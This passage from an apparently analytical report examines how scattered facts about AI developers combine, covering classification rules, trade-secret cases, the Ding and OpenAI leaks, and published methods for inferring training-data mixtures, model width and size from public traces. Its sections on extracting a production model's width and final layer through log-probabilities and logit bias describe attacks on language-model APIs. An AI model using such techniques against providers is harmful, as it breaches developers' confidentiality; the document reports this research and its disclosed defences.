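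Whether the four facts are sensitive individually, only in combination or hardly at all also depends on how many runs a rival can do. With 300 runs, a rival would need to learn only the data mixture. With 20 runs, no pair of choices would be enough, though any three would. A rival that could do 4,096 runs could search every combination without collecting any of the facts.

### When the choices can be tuned one at a time

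The search above is expensive because the rival cannot tell whether one choice is right until the other three are right as well. Suppose instead that the best data mixture is best whatever the schedule, and likewise for the rest. The rival can then test the 16 mixtures with everything else fixed, keep the winner, and move on to the schedules. The number of runs is a sum instead of a product:

16 + 8 + 4 + 8 = 36 runs

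That is well within the budget of 100, so the rival needs none of Larkfield's assets. Stolen facts would still save it runs, but the savings are additive. Knowing the data mixture saves 16 runs, knowing the schedule saves 8, and knowing both saves 24. The aggregation effect has almost disappeared, so Quist's assumption that damage is additive is about right.

Real recipes probably lie somewhere between these extremes. The best learning rate often depends on the batch size, for instance, but many other settings have little effect on each other. Suppose that only the data mixture and the schedule interact. The search then takes 16 × 8 + 4 + 8 = 140 runs, which is over budget. Learning the data mixture cuts it to 20 runs and learning the schedule cuts it to 28, so either fact alone brings it within budget. Learning both the architecture and the post-training order still leaves 128. An official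 who assessed each asset separately would catch both of the dangerous ones. Interaction between choices can therefore make a particular fact valuable without producing a mosaic.

Hugging Face advises developers to test changes in small trial runs. That would be poor advice if every choice in a recipe depended on all the others, so open developers evidently make progress by testing changes separately. This is a reason to expect weaker aggregation effects than the 4,096 combinations suggest. A rival may also settle for a good recipe, which tuning one choice at a time will often find even when it misses the best one.

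However, the example assumes that the rival already knows all the options. Larkfield's rival did not have proofs on its list, so no number of trial runs over the other options would have found them. When the secret is an idea that nobody else is considering, counting saved runs understates the value of the assets that suggest it.

### How many items are too many?

Quantity effects raise a different problem, which *Classification of Compilations of Information* explores with items that are already classified. Quist gives the loss of a Confidential item a damage score of 1, a Secret item 100 and a Top Secret item 10,000. The figures are arbitrary, but if they are roughly right, losing 100 different Confidential items does about as much damage as losing one Secret item, and a file containing 100 of them should be classified Secret.

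Quist thought this rule sound in theory but advised against adopting it. Suppose an employee cleared only for Confidential material reads a report containing 60 Confidential items, and later reads another containing 50 different ones. Neither report is Secret, but the employee now knows 110 items, which the rule would classify as Secret, without having broken any security requirement. Quist asks what the security department would do. It could request a higher clearance for the employee, or penalise someone for giving Secret information to a person without the right clearance, but neither makes much sense.

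Damage in this example is only additive, since each item does 1 unit and 110 items do 110 units. But while damage rises smoothly, the tier changes abruptly at 100 units, so two sets can each be below that threshold and exceed it when combined. Any scheme with tiers has this problem, even if its designers measure damage perfectly.

Quist describes a related puzzle about missile silos, taken from an article by a classifier named E. Smith. The location of one silo is unclassified, but the locations of all 500 are classified. Smith asked how 23, 498 or 499 locations should be classified, and had no answer. The answer depends partly on what the adversary wants. A saboteur who plans to damage one missile needs one location and gains little from the other 499, so the full list is worth less to the saboteur than the sum of its parts. A government planning a strike that leaves no missile to fire back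 needs all 500. For that purpose the last location is worth far more than the first, and the full list is worth more than the sum of its parts.

A guide could set a threshold, such as 50 locations, much as a road authority sets a speed limit. Quist objects more to guidance that gives no number. Some guides on secure communications equipment classified any "substantially complete" inventory, and he asks whether that meant 75 per cent of the items, 85, 95 or 99. An employee who chooses a figure makes an original classification decision without the authority to do so. A stated number would solve that problem, but it would not stop two people from each requesting 49 different locations and combining their lists.

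The four-choice example also applies to an AI developer's logs of failed runs. Each log rules out one of the 4,096 combinations. One log leaves the rival's chance of success at about 2.4 per cent, and 2,000 logs raise it only to 4.8 per cent. With 3,000 logs the chance is 9 per cent, and with 3,996 success is certain, because only 100 combinations remain. Most of the increase comes from the last few hundred logs. This calculation probably understates what a small collection would reveal, because an engineer who sees one data mixture fail under twenty different schedules will drop that mixture without seeing the rest. If so, a limit on the number of logs would have to be much lower than the calculation suggests.

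### Combinations in trade-secret law

Quist's rule that a combination of public components can be a trade secret comes from a federal appeals judge, Anderson (1965), in *Imperial Chemical Industries Limited v. National Distillers and Chemical Corporation*. Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI) had discovered polyethylene, and after an antitrust case a court ordered it to license its process to American applicants. One licensee, which later merged with National Distillers, received ICI's manual, drawings and training on condition that it kept them confidential. In 1963 National agreed to give a Japanese company, Toyo Soda, the information it needed to build and run a polyethylene plant.

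The dispute was about the reactor, which the trial court found had nine main features. Eight were already public, but the ninth, a motor inside the vessel to drive the stirrer, was not. Nobody had published an account of how the nine worked together either, and the court found that producing one from the literature would have taken "vast research, at great expense in money and time". It still allowed National to disclose everything, because it read the contracts as covering only information that came solely from ICI.

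The appeals court disagreed and sent the case back. Anderson held that the account of how the parts worked together could still be ICI's secret, and he wondered why Toyo was paying about $6 million for information it could supposedly get from a technical library. In the four-choice example, this is as if Toyo could find most of the options in the literature but was buying the combination that worked from National.

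Quist cites the case in support of his position, and it partly supports him. A combination of ordinary workshop methods is a trade secret only if someone added a special insight in combining them, which resembles his exception for experts. The reactor also had one secret component, so it is not a clear example of a set whose parts are all harmless. As Anderson noted, a rival that discovers the combination independently may use it.

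Courts have applied the same idea in criminal cases, including the trial of Walter Liew over DuPont's process for making titanium dioxide. According to Midpage's *United States v. Walter Liew*, the judge told the jury that public information could be a trade secret when combined in a novel way. Justia's *United States v. Liew* (2017) records that the appeals court found no error in giving the instruction on compilations.

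Ford licensed software for configuring vehicles from Versata and released a replacement that it had developed during the licence. In a civil case, a jury found that Ford had misappropriated three interdependent combination secrets. Ford objected that Versata had sent it hundreds of documents without identifying the bundles of features that made up the secrets. A federal appeals court rejected that defence in May 2026. According to Faegre Drinker's *Federal Circuit Declines to Impose Heightened Knowledge Requirement for Combination Trade Secrets* (2026), a defendant can be liable without knowing the exact combination, but the plaintiff must still show that the defendant had a duty to keep the material secret or limit its use.

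That ruling would help Larkfield against a contractor who had signed a confidentiality agreement and received the pieces in separate files, but it would not settle how much the combination was worth. According to IP Update's *Federal Circuit*, Versata's jury awarded about $22 million for the trade secrets, the trial judge reduced the award to zero, and the appeals court ordered a new trial on damages.

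A case about insurance quotes comes closer to a quantity effect. The law firm Kilpatrick Townsend describes a 2024 appeals ruling that a company used improper means when it scraped millions of fully public quotes from a competitor's website. The ruling undercuts Quist's point that an adversary may as well have whatever it can collect, because the court found the collection itself improper, though this helps a company only against rivals it can take to court.

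The closest AI cases do not settle the question. Prosecutors of Ding, a former Google engineer, sorted 105 documents about AI chips into seven categories of trade secret. Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* reports government testimony that the documents would let him skip large parts of the design of an AI supercomputer, and the defence's argument that some of the information was already in patents. *United States v. Ding tests the limits of economic espionage* (Adams and Brown, 2026) reports that a court has since overturned his economic espionage convictions over whether prosecutors had proved that he meant to benefit a foreign government.

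In the other case, xAI sued to block a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. It argued that the summaries would give competitors a roadmap for reverse-engineering its models, according to JD Supra's *Court Upholds California AI Transparency Law, Rejecting X.AI's Trade Secret Defense*. A federal judge refused an injunction in March 2026. *Trade Secrets 2026* (Nathan, Jameson and Hadzimehmodovic, 2026) reports that the judge accepted that datasets and details about them could hypothetically be trade secrets but found xAI's claims too general and abstract. Farella Braun + Martel's *Why Distinguishing Trade Secrets From Public Knowledge Matters* advises companies that rely on a combination to define how its sequence or integration differs from normal industry practice. For Larkfield, that would mean telling the court that it practises on proofs to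 improve contract review.

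## What have outsiders worked out from AI developers' public traces?

xAI told a court that publishing summaries of its training data would give competitors a roadmap. Since 2024, researchers have tested predictions like this on several developers, using only things that anyone may download, buy or look up. They have recovered a few hidden facts exactly, each from a single artefact. When they had to combine several artefacts, their results were much rougher, and almost all concerned the size of a model or the scale of its training rather than the training recipe.

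### Training data, from a published tokenizer

Developers build a tokenizer's vocabulary from a sample of text, and most use byte-pair encoding. This procedure starts from single bytes (roughly, single characters), merges the neighbouring pair that occurs most often in the sample into a new token, and repeats this tens of thousands of times. Splitting new text requires the full list of merges in order, so anyone who has the tokenizer also has a ranking of what was common in the sample. In the list for OpenAI's GPT-4o, a semicolon followed by a line break comes 52nd, which suggests that the sample contained a lot of computer code.

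Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Data Mixture Inference*, turned this ranking into proportions. Each merge gives a set of inequalities, because the merged pair must have been at least as common as every other pair at that step. Suppose a sample contains only English and code, and that some pairs occur this often in equal amounts of each:

| Pair | English | Code |
|---|---|---|
| t, h | 30 | 5 |
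| i, n | 25 | 2 |
| semicolon, line break | 0 | 20 |
| opening bracket, closing bracket | 0 | 10 |

Let c be the share of code. If the semicolon pair came before "th" in the list, then

20c ≥ 5c + 30(1 − c), so c ≥ 0.67

If "in" came before the brackets, then

2c + 25(1 − c) ≥ 10c, so c ≤ 0.76

Two comparisons place the share of code between 67 and 76 per cent, and a real merge list yields billions of such comparisons. An outsider doesn't know the true counts, so Hayase and colleagues estimated them from public text of each kind. They then looked for the proportions that violated the inequalities from these comparisons by the smallest total amount.

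The researchers tested the method on tokenizers they had trained on known mixtures. With 112 languages, the typical error was about 0.01 percentage points per language. With five kinds of mostly English material, such as books, web pages and code, it was about 1.4 points, because books and web pages share most of their vocabulary. The method was also less accurate when the reference text differed from the tokenizer's training text. For ten languages, counting pairs in Wikipedia when the tokenizer had been trained on general web pages raised the typical error from about 0.015 points to 1.7. Outsiders studying a commercial tokenizer always face a similar mismatch, because they don't have its training text.

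The commercial results mostly agreed with what developers had disclosed, where they had disclosed anything.

| Tokenizer first released with | Inferred mixture | What the developer had said |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 99.1% English, with books making up 15.4% of the whole | English web pages; no mention of books as a source |
| GPT-3.5 | 62.6% code | An early model in the family trained on text and code |
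| GPT-4o | 39.0% non-English, with 68 languages above 0.1% | More multilingual than before |
| Claude 1 and 2 | 57.5% code, 38.8% English | Very little |
| LLaMA | 23.1% books, 11.3% web pages | 4.5% books, 82% web pages (for the model's own training data) |

The last row matters most because Meta had published the proportions for LLaMA, and they are very different from the inferred ones. Hayase and colleagues suspect that Meta trained the tokenizer on a separate sample with many more books. If so, the inferred proportions may be right for the tokenizer's training data but misleading about the model's. The 57.5 per cent figure for Claude could have the same problem, and nobody outside Anthropic can tell. For GPT-NeoX, an open model whose training data is public, the inferred mixture was broadly consistent with the real one.

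A tokenizer may not reflect its own developer's data. Meta copied the first 100,000 merges of the Llama 3 tokenizer from GPT-3.5's and added 27,744 of its own, so Hayase and colleagues analysed only the additions. Google's open Gemma models use part of the tokenizer from Gemini, its closed model. The team thinks Google probably just shortened Gemini's list, in which case the figures for Gemma would also hold for Gemini. Only this inference about Gemini combines two facts, as the others each come from a single artefact, with public text for comparison.

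Developers have had a good reason to keep publishing tokenizers, because customers pay by the token and want to estimate or check their bills. *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* (2025) lists downloadable tokenizers for models from Meta, Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek. Claude 3's tokenizer is closed, but Anthropic made that change before Hayase and colleagues published. *Can Released LLM Vocabularies Support Token-Level Estimation of Hidden Corpora?* (2026) calls the 2024 output coarse because it gives a share for each language or type of source. The 2026 paper tries to estimate how common individual tokens were. It also describes PoCTrace, a 2025 method that estimates the prevalence of polluted Chinese tokens from their position in the vocabulary.

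Even a perfect estimate would not show how the developer filtered the text, which documents it chose, or when in training it used them. A rival would learn that a competitor had relied heavily on code, but would still have to find out what kind of code helps.

### Architecture, from a model's interface

Programs usually access a commercial model through an API, an interface that takes in text and returns the model's output. In early 2024 some APIs also returned log-probabilities, which show how likely the model was to produce particular tokens, and let customers add a bias that made chosen tokens more or less likely. Two teams showed at about the same time that these features exposed a model's width, or hidden dimension, which is how many numbers the model uses to represent its state just before it scores every token in its vocabulary.

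Suppose a toy model has a vocabulary of three words but a width of only two. It might score the first word a, the second b, and the third a + b. Someone who sees only the scores would soon notice that the third always equals the sum of the other two, and would conclude that the model has just two numbers to work with. In general, if h is the list of hidden numbers, W is the fixed table of the final layer and z is the list of scores, then

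z = W × h

The number of independent score lists can't exceed the model's width, however large the vocabulary. An observer collects lists until every new one is a combination of earlier ones, then counts the independent ones.

This is inference from one artefact, but it also depends on the number of lists collected, with an unusually sharp threshold. An observer learns almost nothing about a model's width from one list. With 2,000 lists from a model of width 2,048, the observer knows only that the width is at least 2,000. Slightly more than 2,048 lists are enough to determine the width.

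In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) used queries to work out the widths of five OpenAI models, with the company's permission. They found widths of 1,024 for ada, 2,048 for babbage and 1,536 for babbage-002, spending a dollar or two on queries for each. OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were exactly right but asked the team not to publish the two for GPT-3.5 models. The team also recovered the whole final layer of ada and babbage, apart from an unavoidable mathematical ambiguity, for under $20.

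Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, estimated the width of a version of GPT-3.5 but had no confirmation of the result. Their raw estimate was between 4,600 and 4,650. They thought this was too high, because faulty outputs can only raise the estimate, and guessed 4,096 because developers traditionally choose powers of two. They then guessed that the model had about 7 billion active parameters (the learned numbers it uses for each token), because most known models of that width have about that many.

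Both guesses are plausible, but the first relies on a rule with many exceptions. The widths of OpenAI's babbage-002 (1,536) and two of the four LLaMA models (5,120 and 6,656) are not powers of two. The second guess relies on the first. Each guess also adds a generalization about how people build models to what was measured in this model, so the conclusion is much less reliable than the measurement.

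Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequences from learning the final layer. Finlayson and colleagues wrote that knowing the width would not help a competitor improve its own model. They argued that developers should see the method as a benefit, because customers can use it to detect unannounced changes to a model. OpenAI evidently saw some harm in the width becoming known, at least for models still in use.

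Carlini and colleagues warned the affected companies before publishing, and OpenAI and Google changed their APIs. The team had proposed, among other defences, barring customers from using the bias and seeing log-probabilities in the same query, because having both made the attack about ten times cheaper. Each feature had ordinary uses, and most of the danger came from combining them. This is close to an aggregation effect, but not a pure one, because the bias alone could still reveal the model's width, at greater cost. The team also showed that a developer could pad the final layer to make the model appear wider than it is, so outsiders who rely on public traces have to consider that someone may have planted them.

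According to *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (2025), by October 2025 OpenAI was the only major commercial provider that still offered log-probabilities, and only for a few models. The 2024 methods therefore no longer work on most commercial APIs.

The most ambitious attempt to get round the restrictions came from Ellis, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access*. Their method assumes that the API returns one log-probability for each token the model produces and allows no bias. It estimates the width from very large numbers of these, and then uses the time that the model takes to respond to long inputs. For those inputs, the time is roughly

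time = constant + k × depth × (input length)² × width

where depth is the number of layers and k is a number estimated from open models. Once the width is known, the timing gives the depth, and the two together give the approximate number of parameters. With the proportions of Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, and leaving out the vocabulary tables, the formula is

parameters ≈ 13 × depth × width²

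A model with 32 layers and a width of 4,096 would have about 7 billion.

This is a true aggregation effect, because the log-probabilities alone do not give the depth and the timing alone cannot distinguish a deep, narrow model from a shallow, wide one. However, errors carry over from one step to the next. If the width estimate is 20 per cent too low, the depth estimate will be 25 per cent too high, because the timing fixes only the product of width and depth. The parameter count will then be 20 per cent too low.

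Ellis and colleagues tested the method on 32 open models, none with more than 30 billion parameters, whose true dimensions they could look up. The width estimates were off by 23 per cent on average, though four were exactly right. In a test of the whole chain on the larger models, average errors were about 40 per cent for width, 25 per cent for depth and 65 per cent for parameters. The method typically used around 400 billion tokens per model. At an illustrative price of a dollar per million tokens, a rough estimate of one model's size would cost $400,000, whereas in 2024 finding the exact width of some of OpenAI's models cost a few hundred dollars at most. The restrictions seem to have worked fairly well, though not completely.

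### Size, from what a model remembers

Other researchers have estimated model size without using log-probabilities. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, asks models obscure factual questions, such as the founding year of a little-known institution. A model can't work out such a fact by reasoning, so it has to store it, and storage takes parameters. Li gave about 1,300 questions to 93 open models of known size and found that each tenfold increase in parameters added about 16 percentage points to the score. This relationship can be used to estimate a closed model's size from its score.

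Here too, one correct answer shows almost nothing about a model's size, but more than a thousand together give a rough estimate. When Li left each open model out of the calibration in turn and predicted its size from the others, 72 per cent of predictions were within a factor of two, and one was seven times too high. The 90 per cent range extends by a factor of about 3.2 in each direction. For GPT-5.5, the estimate is 4.7 trillion parameters and the range is 1.5 trillion to 15.1 trillion. Only two of the open models had more than a trillion parameters, so the estimates for the largest closed models are less certain still.

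Scores rise by 16 points for each tenfold increase in parameters, so a five-point change in score roughly doubles or halves the estimated size. If a model refuses 10% of the questions, all of which it could have answered correctly, it loses ten points and its estimate falls to less than a quarter of its real size. Something like this probably happened with Anthropic's Claude Opus models, for which Li's estimates fall from about 1.3 trillion parameters for version 4.6 to 538 billion for 4.7 and 236 billion for 4.8. The later models refuse far more often, so Li doesn't believe that they shrank and treats the figures as lower bounds.

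In *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization*, Nikolić (2026) estimates a model's size from how well it continues fragments of well-known texts, instead of using obscure facts, and from the start claims only lower bounds. The results correctly rank models within developers' own product ranges. They also suggest that some developers have made successive models much larger while others have kept theirs below a certain size. A rival could learn something about strategy from this, but not how to train a model of either size.

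Combining methods reduces the uncertainty only slightly. According to Li, estimates from a model's price and speed are uncertain by a factor of two or more. If a factor of two were the 90 per cent range, and the errors were independent of those in Li's own estimate, the best combination of the two estimates would still be uncertain by a factor of about 1.8.

### Compute, from buildings and budgets

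Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry, does the most systematic work assembling scattered evidence. Its estimate of what OpenAI spent on training GPT-4.5 uses three inputs, each given as a range from the 10th to the 90th percentile.

| Input | Low | High | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 processors | 40,000 | 100,000 | Satellite images of a Microsoft site in Arizona, and a third party's estimate |
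| Length of run | 90 days | 165 days | Likely start in May and end in September |
| Price per processor-hour | $1.50 | $3 | General market rates |

Multiplying the low values gives 86 million processor-hours and a cost of $130 million. The high values give 396 million hours and $1.2 billion. The three inputs are unlikely to all be at the same extreme, and if their errors are independent, the equivalent range for the cost is roughly $200 million to $750 million.

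No single input reveals the cost, so this is an aggregation effect by association, much like Larkfield's. The estimate also depends on links that the inputs do not supply. For example, a satellite image can show how big a site is but not which model OpenAI trained there. If that link is wrong, more precise counting won't correct the estimate.

Epoch AI keeps a separate list of models that took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train, and it grades each estimate by the quality of the evidence.

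| Model | Estimated operations | Grade | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangu Ultra | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | High precision | Parameter count and dataset size |
| Grok-2 | 3.0 × 10²⁵ | High precision | Training time, available hardware, and statements by xAI and Elon Musk |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1.6 × 10²⁵ | Low precision | Benchmark scores |
| GPT-4.1 | Over 10²⁵ | Speculative | Better performance than GPT-4.5, and more hardware available to OpenAI |

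Epoch's training compute estimates get good grades when the model's developer disclosed a lot. For Pangu Ultra, the calculation is little more than multiplying the disclosed parameter and token counts by six, since training takes about six operations per parameter for each token. When developers disclose less, Epoch has to infer compute from the model's performance. If a developer had found an unusually efficient recipe, which is what a rival would most like to discover, Epoch would mistake the efficiency for a larger training run.

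The same list gives a low-precision estimate of 6.4 × 10²⁵ operations for GPT-4.5, which is hard to reconcile with the cost estimate, although both are careful readings of public evidence. An H100 can perform at most about 10¹⁵ operations per second at the numerical precision developers commonly use for training. At a typical 40 per cent of that speed, even the smallest and shortest run in Epoch's range would have performed about 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, nearly twice the listed figure. One estimate may be older than the other, and Epoch notes that it has better evidence on the cluster and the length of the run than on the number of operations.

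Past patterns can also mislead. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI increased training compute about a hundredfold with each whole-number generation of GPT until GPT-5, which Epoch estimates used less than GPT-4.5. Anyone extrapolating from the earlier models would have greatly overestimated GPT-5's training compute. Epoch also calls its figures for OpenAI's research spending "quite uncertain", because they come from a news outlet's projections. Those projections split the 2024 total into $3 billion for training models and $1 billion for the amortisation of research compute, and Epoch isn't sure what the division means.

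Such estimates could still help a competitor plan its budget or a government monitor the industry. An engineer who learned that GPT-4.5 had cost $400 million to train would know roughly how ambitious the project was, but would learn nothing about the choice of data or the order of the training stages.

### Job advertisements

Little published evidence shows that job advertisements reveal an AI developer's plans. The closest thing to a test is Al Ameen's study of synthetic firms, in which automated readers did little better than guessing. Epoch lists no job advertisements among the evidence for its GPT-4.5 estimate.

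Old advertisements that seem to anticipate a later product are easy to find but are weak evidence, because developers also advertise for projects they abandon and for skills that every competitor wants. A fair test would give readers all of a developer's advertisements from one year, ask them to predict its next releases, and compare their predictions with those of people who had read only the news. Until someone runs this test, the risk from Larkfield's advertisement is a reasonable inference about how advertisements could contribute to a mosaic, but no documented case supports it.

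### Guessing how OpenAI built o1

Attempts to reproduce o1 come closest to reconstructing a training recipe. OpenAI released a preview of the model, which worked through hard problems at length before answering, in September 2024. OpenAI said reinforcement learning was the main technique behind it but did not publish the details. Other researchers could work from that statement, the model's visible behaviour and years of published work on similar ideas.

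Within weeks of o1's release, Qin and colleagues proposed "journey learning" in *O1 Replication Journey* (2024). They thought a model should learn from whole attempts at a problem, including mistakes and recoveries, and not just from clean solutions. According to their second report, *O1 Replication Journey -- Part 2* (2024), they used tree search, which explores many branching solution paths, and selected routes that went wrong before reaching the right answer. A language model then added passages identifying and correcting the errors. Trained on only 327 examples, their model beat a conventionally trained one by more than 8 per cent on a set of mathematics problems.

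That result showed that the method was some improvement over conventional training, but not that OpenAI used it, because several quite different methods could have passed the same test. Researchers who infer a training method from hints usually face this difficulty, since no benchmark score can confirm a guess about how someone else trained a model. Carlini and colleagues, by contrast, could ask OpenAI whether a number was right.

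The second report turned to distillation, in which one model learns from the outputs of a stronger one. According to its subtitle, the resulting model surpassed o1-preview through "simple distillation". Distillation produced long worked solutions more reliably and with fewer resources than tree search. It also avoided the original question of how OpenAI first got its results, since a team that can copy them has less need to know.

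In December, *Scaling of Search and Learning* (2024) proposed a four-part roadmap: prepare a model with some reasoning ability, design rewards, use search to produce good solutions, and train the model on what the search found. The paper recommended dense rewards, which give feedback throughout a solution as well as at the end. Every part was consistent with what OpenAI had said, but so were versions without the search or the dense rewards.

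In January 2025, the Chinese developer DeepSeek published its R1 model and a paper on how it was trained. DeepSeek first trained the model on a few thousand long worked solutions. It then used reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, with simple rules to score the final answer and its format. The outsiders had therefore been right about reinforcement learning, and the roadmap was right that some preparation helps. But DeepSeek's list of unsuccessful attempts included tree search and reward models that judge each step of a solution, so two of the more elaborate ideas in circulation turned out to be unnecessary for a model of this kind.

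R1 showed how a developer could build a model like o1, but not how OpenAI built o1. OpenAI may have used search in some form, and the guesses about o1 remain unconfirmed. It is also unclear how much OpenAI's hints helped DeepSeek. The news that reinforcement learning could produce such a model probably helped every competitor choose which experiments to run, but it came from a single public statement, so competitors didn't have to piece it together.

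The public hints narrowed the search but did not identify the recipe. Like the rival in the four-choice example, outsiders knew most of the options but could not tell which to pick. They lacked, among other things, a record of failed approaches. A team that spent the autumn of 2024 building tree search could have saved much of that time by reading a page of DeepSeek's internal notes.

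## What have leaks and thefts of working files exposed?

Companies rarely see a rival's internal notes unless someone steals them or an employee publishes them by mistake. Courts and reporters have documented four such incidents since 2022 in reasonable detail. An engineer copied files from Google, a hacker read OpenAI's staff forum, and Anthropic accidentally released two batches of its files within days of each other.

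The loss of many files is an aggregation problem only if the set revealed more than its most revealing item. This test has to be applied to one fact at a time, because two unrelated secrets in the same folder reveal more than either one does alone, even if nobody combines them. Suppose someone had written at the top of the Heron evaluation log that proofs were still helping with contracts. The log alone would then have revealed Larkfield's finding, and the advertisement and the cluster configuration would hardly have mattered. Larkfield's mistake would have been to put the log in a low tier. Without the note, no single file would have been in the wrong tier, and the loss would have been an aggregation effect.

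To run the test, outsiders need to know which files got out, what readers inferred from them, and whether those inferences were correct. Developers rarely confirm such inferences. Outsiders come close to knowing all three things for only two of the four incidents, both at Anthropic, and neither exposed a training recipe.

### The files that Linwei Ding copied from Google

Ding joined Google in 2019 and worked on software for its AI data centres. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), he began uploading confidential files to a personal account in May 2022 and continued for almost a year. During that time he agreed to become chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up, and he then founded his own, Zhisuan. He told investors he could replicate Google's computing platform.

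Courthouse News' *Former Google engineer convicted of stealing AI trade secrets for Chinese companies* reports the government's total as 1,255 documents, or about 14,000 pages. Prosecutors called 105 of them trade secrets, and those came to 2,425 pages, according to The Wire China. The government did not claim that the other 1,150 documents, which made up more than four-fifths of the pages, were trade secrets. Some were probably trivial, since Ding, the engineer, kept all sorts of notes in the same app, including a summary of a self-help book.

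Three of the indictment's seven categories of trade secret concerned the AI chips that Google designs itself, called Tensor Processing Units. They covered the chip's components, the machines and larger systems built from it, and the software that runs them. Two more covered the machines and software that Google built around graphics processors bought from another company, and the last two covered a custom network card and its software. Together, the seven categories describe the infrastructure on which Google trains its models, from the inside of one chip to the programs that make thousands of chips work as a single computer. They do not include the training data or methods.

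The two sides disputed how sensitive Google considered the documents. The indictment stated that Google restricted all seven categories to employees whose jobs related to them. At trial, Bloomberg Government reported, the defence said that more than 160,000 employees could open many of the 105 documents, and that some had no confidentiality notice. Ding's lawyers also pointed out that one item Google had marked "Confidential" was an image of a cartoon, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026). Access for 160,000 people is hard to describe as restricted, but Google did restrict some material, and its logs showed that the system refused Ding access to certain documents in December 2023.

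Even accurate labels might not have stopped Ding. He pasted text and screenshots into Apple's Notes app, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded those. A member of Google's security team testified that this removed details such as the author's identity and the original folder, which the monitoring software used to recognise sensitive files. Google noticed when Ding uploaded 66 more files in December 2023. Its investigator, unaware of the earlier uploads, closed the case after having Ding sign a statement that he had deleted the 66 files.

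### Did Ding's documents add up to more than their parts?

Ding's lawyer, Lora Krsulich, compared what he had copied to a single piece of a complex puzzle. She argued that the documents were not valuable on their own because the value came from the billions of dollars Google had put into its infrastructure. This argument would be stronger if Ding had taken only one document, but with 105, the defense has to explain why they would not be valuable in combination.

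The expert witnesses came closer to answering that question. The government presented testimony about skipped design work, while Steve Novak, an expert for the defence, found it "very implausible" that anyone could use the 105 documents to replicate the system or even parts of it. Both claims could be true, since a team might save years of design work and still be unable to build the system. But neither claim compares the whole set with its most useful document, so neither settles whether there was an aggregation effect.

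The jury's findings are more informative. Jurors had to mark which documents they believed were trade secrets that Ding had stolen. They convicted him on all fourteen counts after less than three hours. But according to a defence motion quoted in MLex's *Former Google AI engineer Ding seeks new trial* (2026), they also found that the government had failed to prove 97 of the 112 alleged trade secrets, leaving 15.

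If those 15 were individual documents, the jury decided that each was secret and valuable on its own. Any of them that Google had left open to most of its staff were therefore mislabelled. The other 97 could still have been harmful, because the government may have failed to prove that an item was secret, that it was valuable, that Google had protected it or that Ding had stolen it.

The total of 112 is seven more than the number of documents, and there were seven categories. The jurors may therefore have ruled on each category as a whole as well as on each document, though this is a guess from the arithmetic. If so, they could have accepted a category as a secret while rejecting most of the documents in it, which would be the closest thing to an official finding that AI documents were sensitive only in combination.

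The defence also argued that prosecutors should have identified which parts of each document were secret. The Justice Department replied that the argument misunderstood both the law and the secrets (MLex, 2026). Its position is at least compatible with the idea behind combination trade secrets.

There is little sign that anyone combined the files. Prosecutors offered no evidence that Ding had forwarded the alleged secrets to anybody, or that he had opened the notes after uploading them. They did allege that he sent MiraclePlus, a Chinese start-up incubator, a video in which he explained Google's technology as if it were his own product. In April 2023, after eleven months of uploads, an investment firm turned down the project because the pitch left out too many technical points. Either the documents lacked the necessary detail, or Ding was unwilling or unable to present it.

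Google's technology may also have been hard to use elsewhere. A recruiter told Ding that one Chinese company had doubts about hiring him because Google had developed most of its infrastructure itself and integrated it so closely. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call this low transferability. A design document for one layer is less useful to a company without the layers above and below it. Someone with documents for every layer might overcome that problem, which is a reason to take the risk of combining them seriously. But Ding had documents on many of the layers and several years' experience with those layers, and the judge still found that he had never used the documents to build a product, according to the defence filing described in MLex's *Ex-Google engineer seeks home confinement in trade secrets case* (2026).

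The judge, Vince Chhabria, acquitted Ding of economic espionage in August 2026 but upheld the seven convictions for stealing trade secrets. On 1 September he sentenced Ding to a day less than twelve months in prison and two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay more than $189,000, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. The Justice Department is appealing to have the espionage counts restored, according to Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026), and Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. In October the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan, MiraclePlus and three companies linked to MiraclePlus. MiraclePlus denied investing in Zhisuan, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google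 AI secrets case*.

### OpenAI's staff forum

In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and copied details about the design of its technology from a forum where employees discussed their latest work. This account comes from two anonymous sources in a New York Times article, which The Star ran as *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024). The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. According to ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach* (2024), the hacker is not believed to have obtained any training data, algorithms, results or customer data.

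A forum post can explain an algorithmic insight without including any code, so a hacker could hardly have taken design details but no algorithms, unless "algorithms" here means code.

OpenAI's executives told staff about the intrusion in April 2023 but did not announce it publicly or inform the FBI. They believed that the hacker had taken nothing about customers or partners and was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. Neither reason shows how sensitive they thought the posts were. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who then worked at OpenAI, wrote to the board after the breach that the company was doing too little to keep its secrets from China and other foreign adversaries. OpenAI later said it disagreed with many of his claims about its work.

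Employees on a forum have often already combined information that would be scattered across a folder of files. On a staff forum at Larkfield, the recruiter might ask what the Heron team does, and the engineer might reply in two sentences that proofs are improving contract review. Anyone who copied the forum would need only that reply. So if the OpenAI hacker did learn something important, it could easily have been from a single post. That would count as mislabelling under the test, although a company would struggle to label every reply on a forum.

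None of this can be checked, because OpenAI has not published the posts and the press accounts do not establish which ones the hacker copied, whether anyone else read them, or whether a competitor used them.

### Two accidental releases at Anthropic

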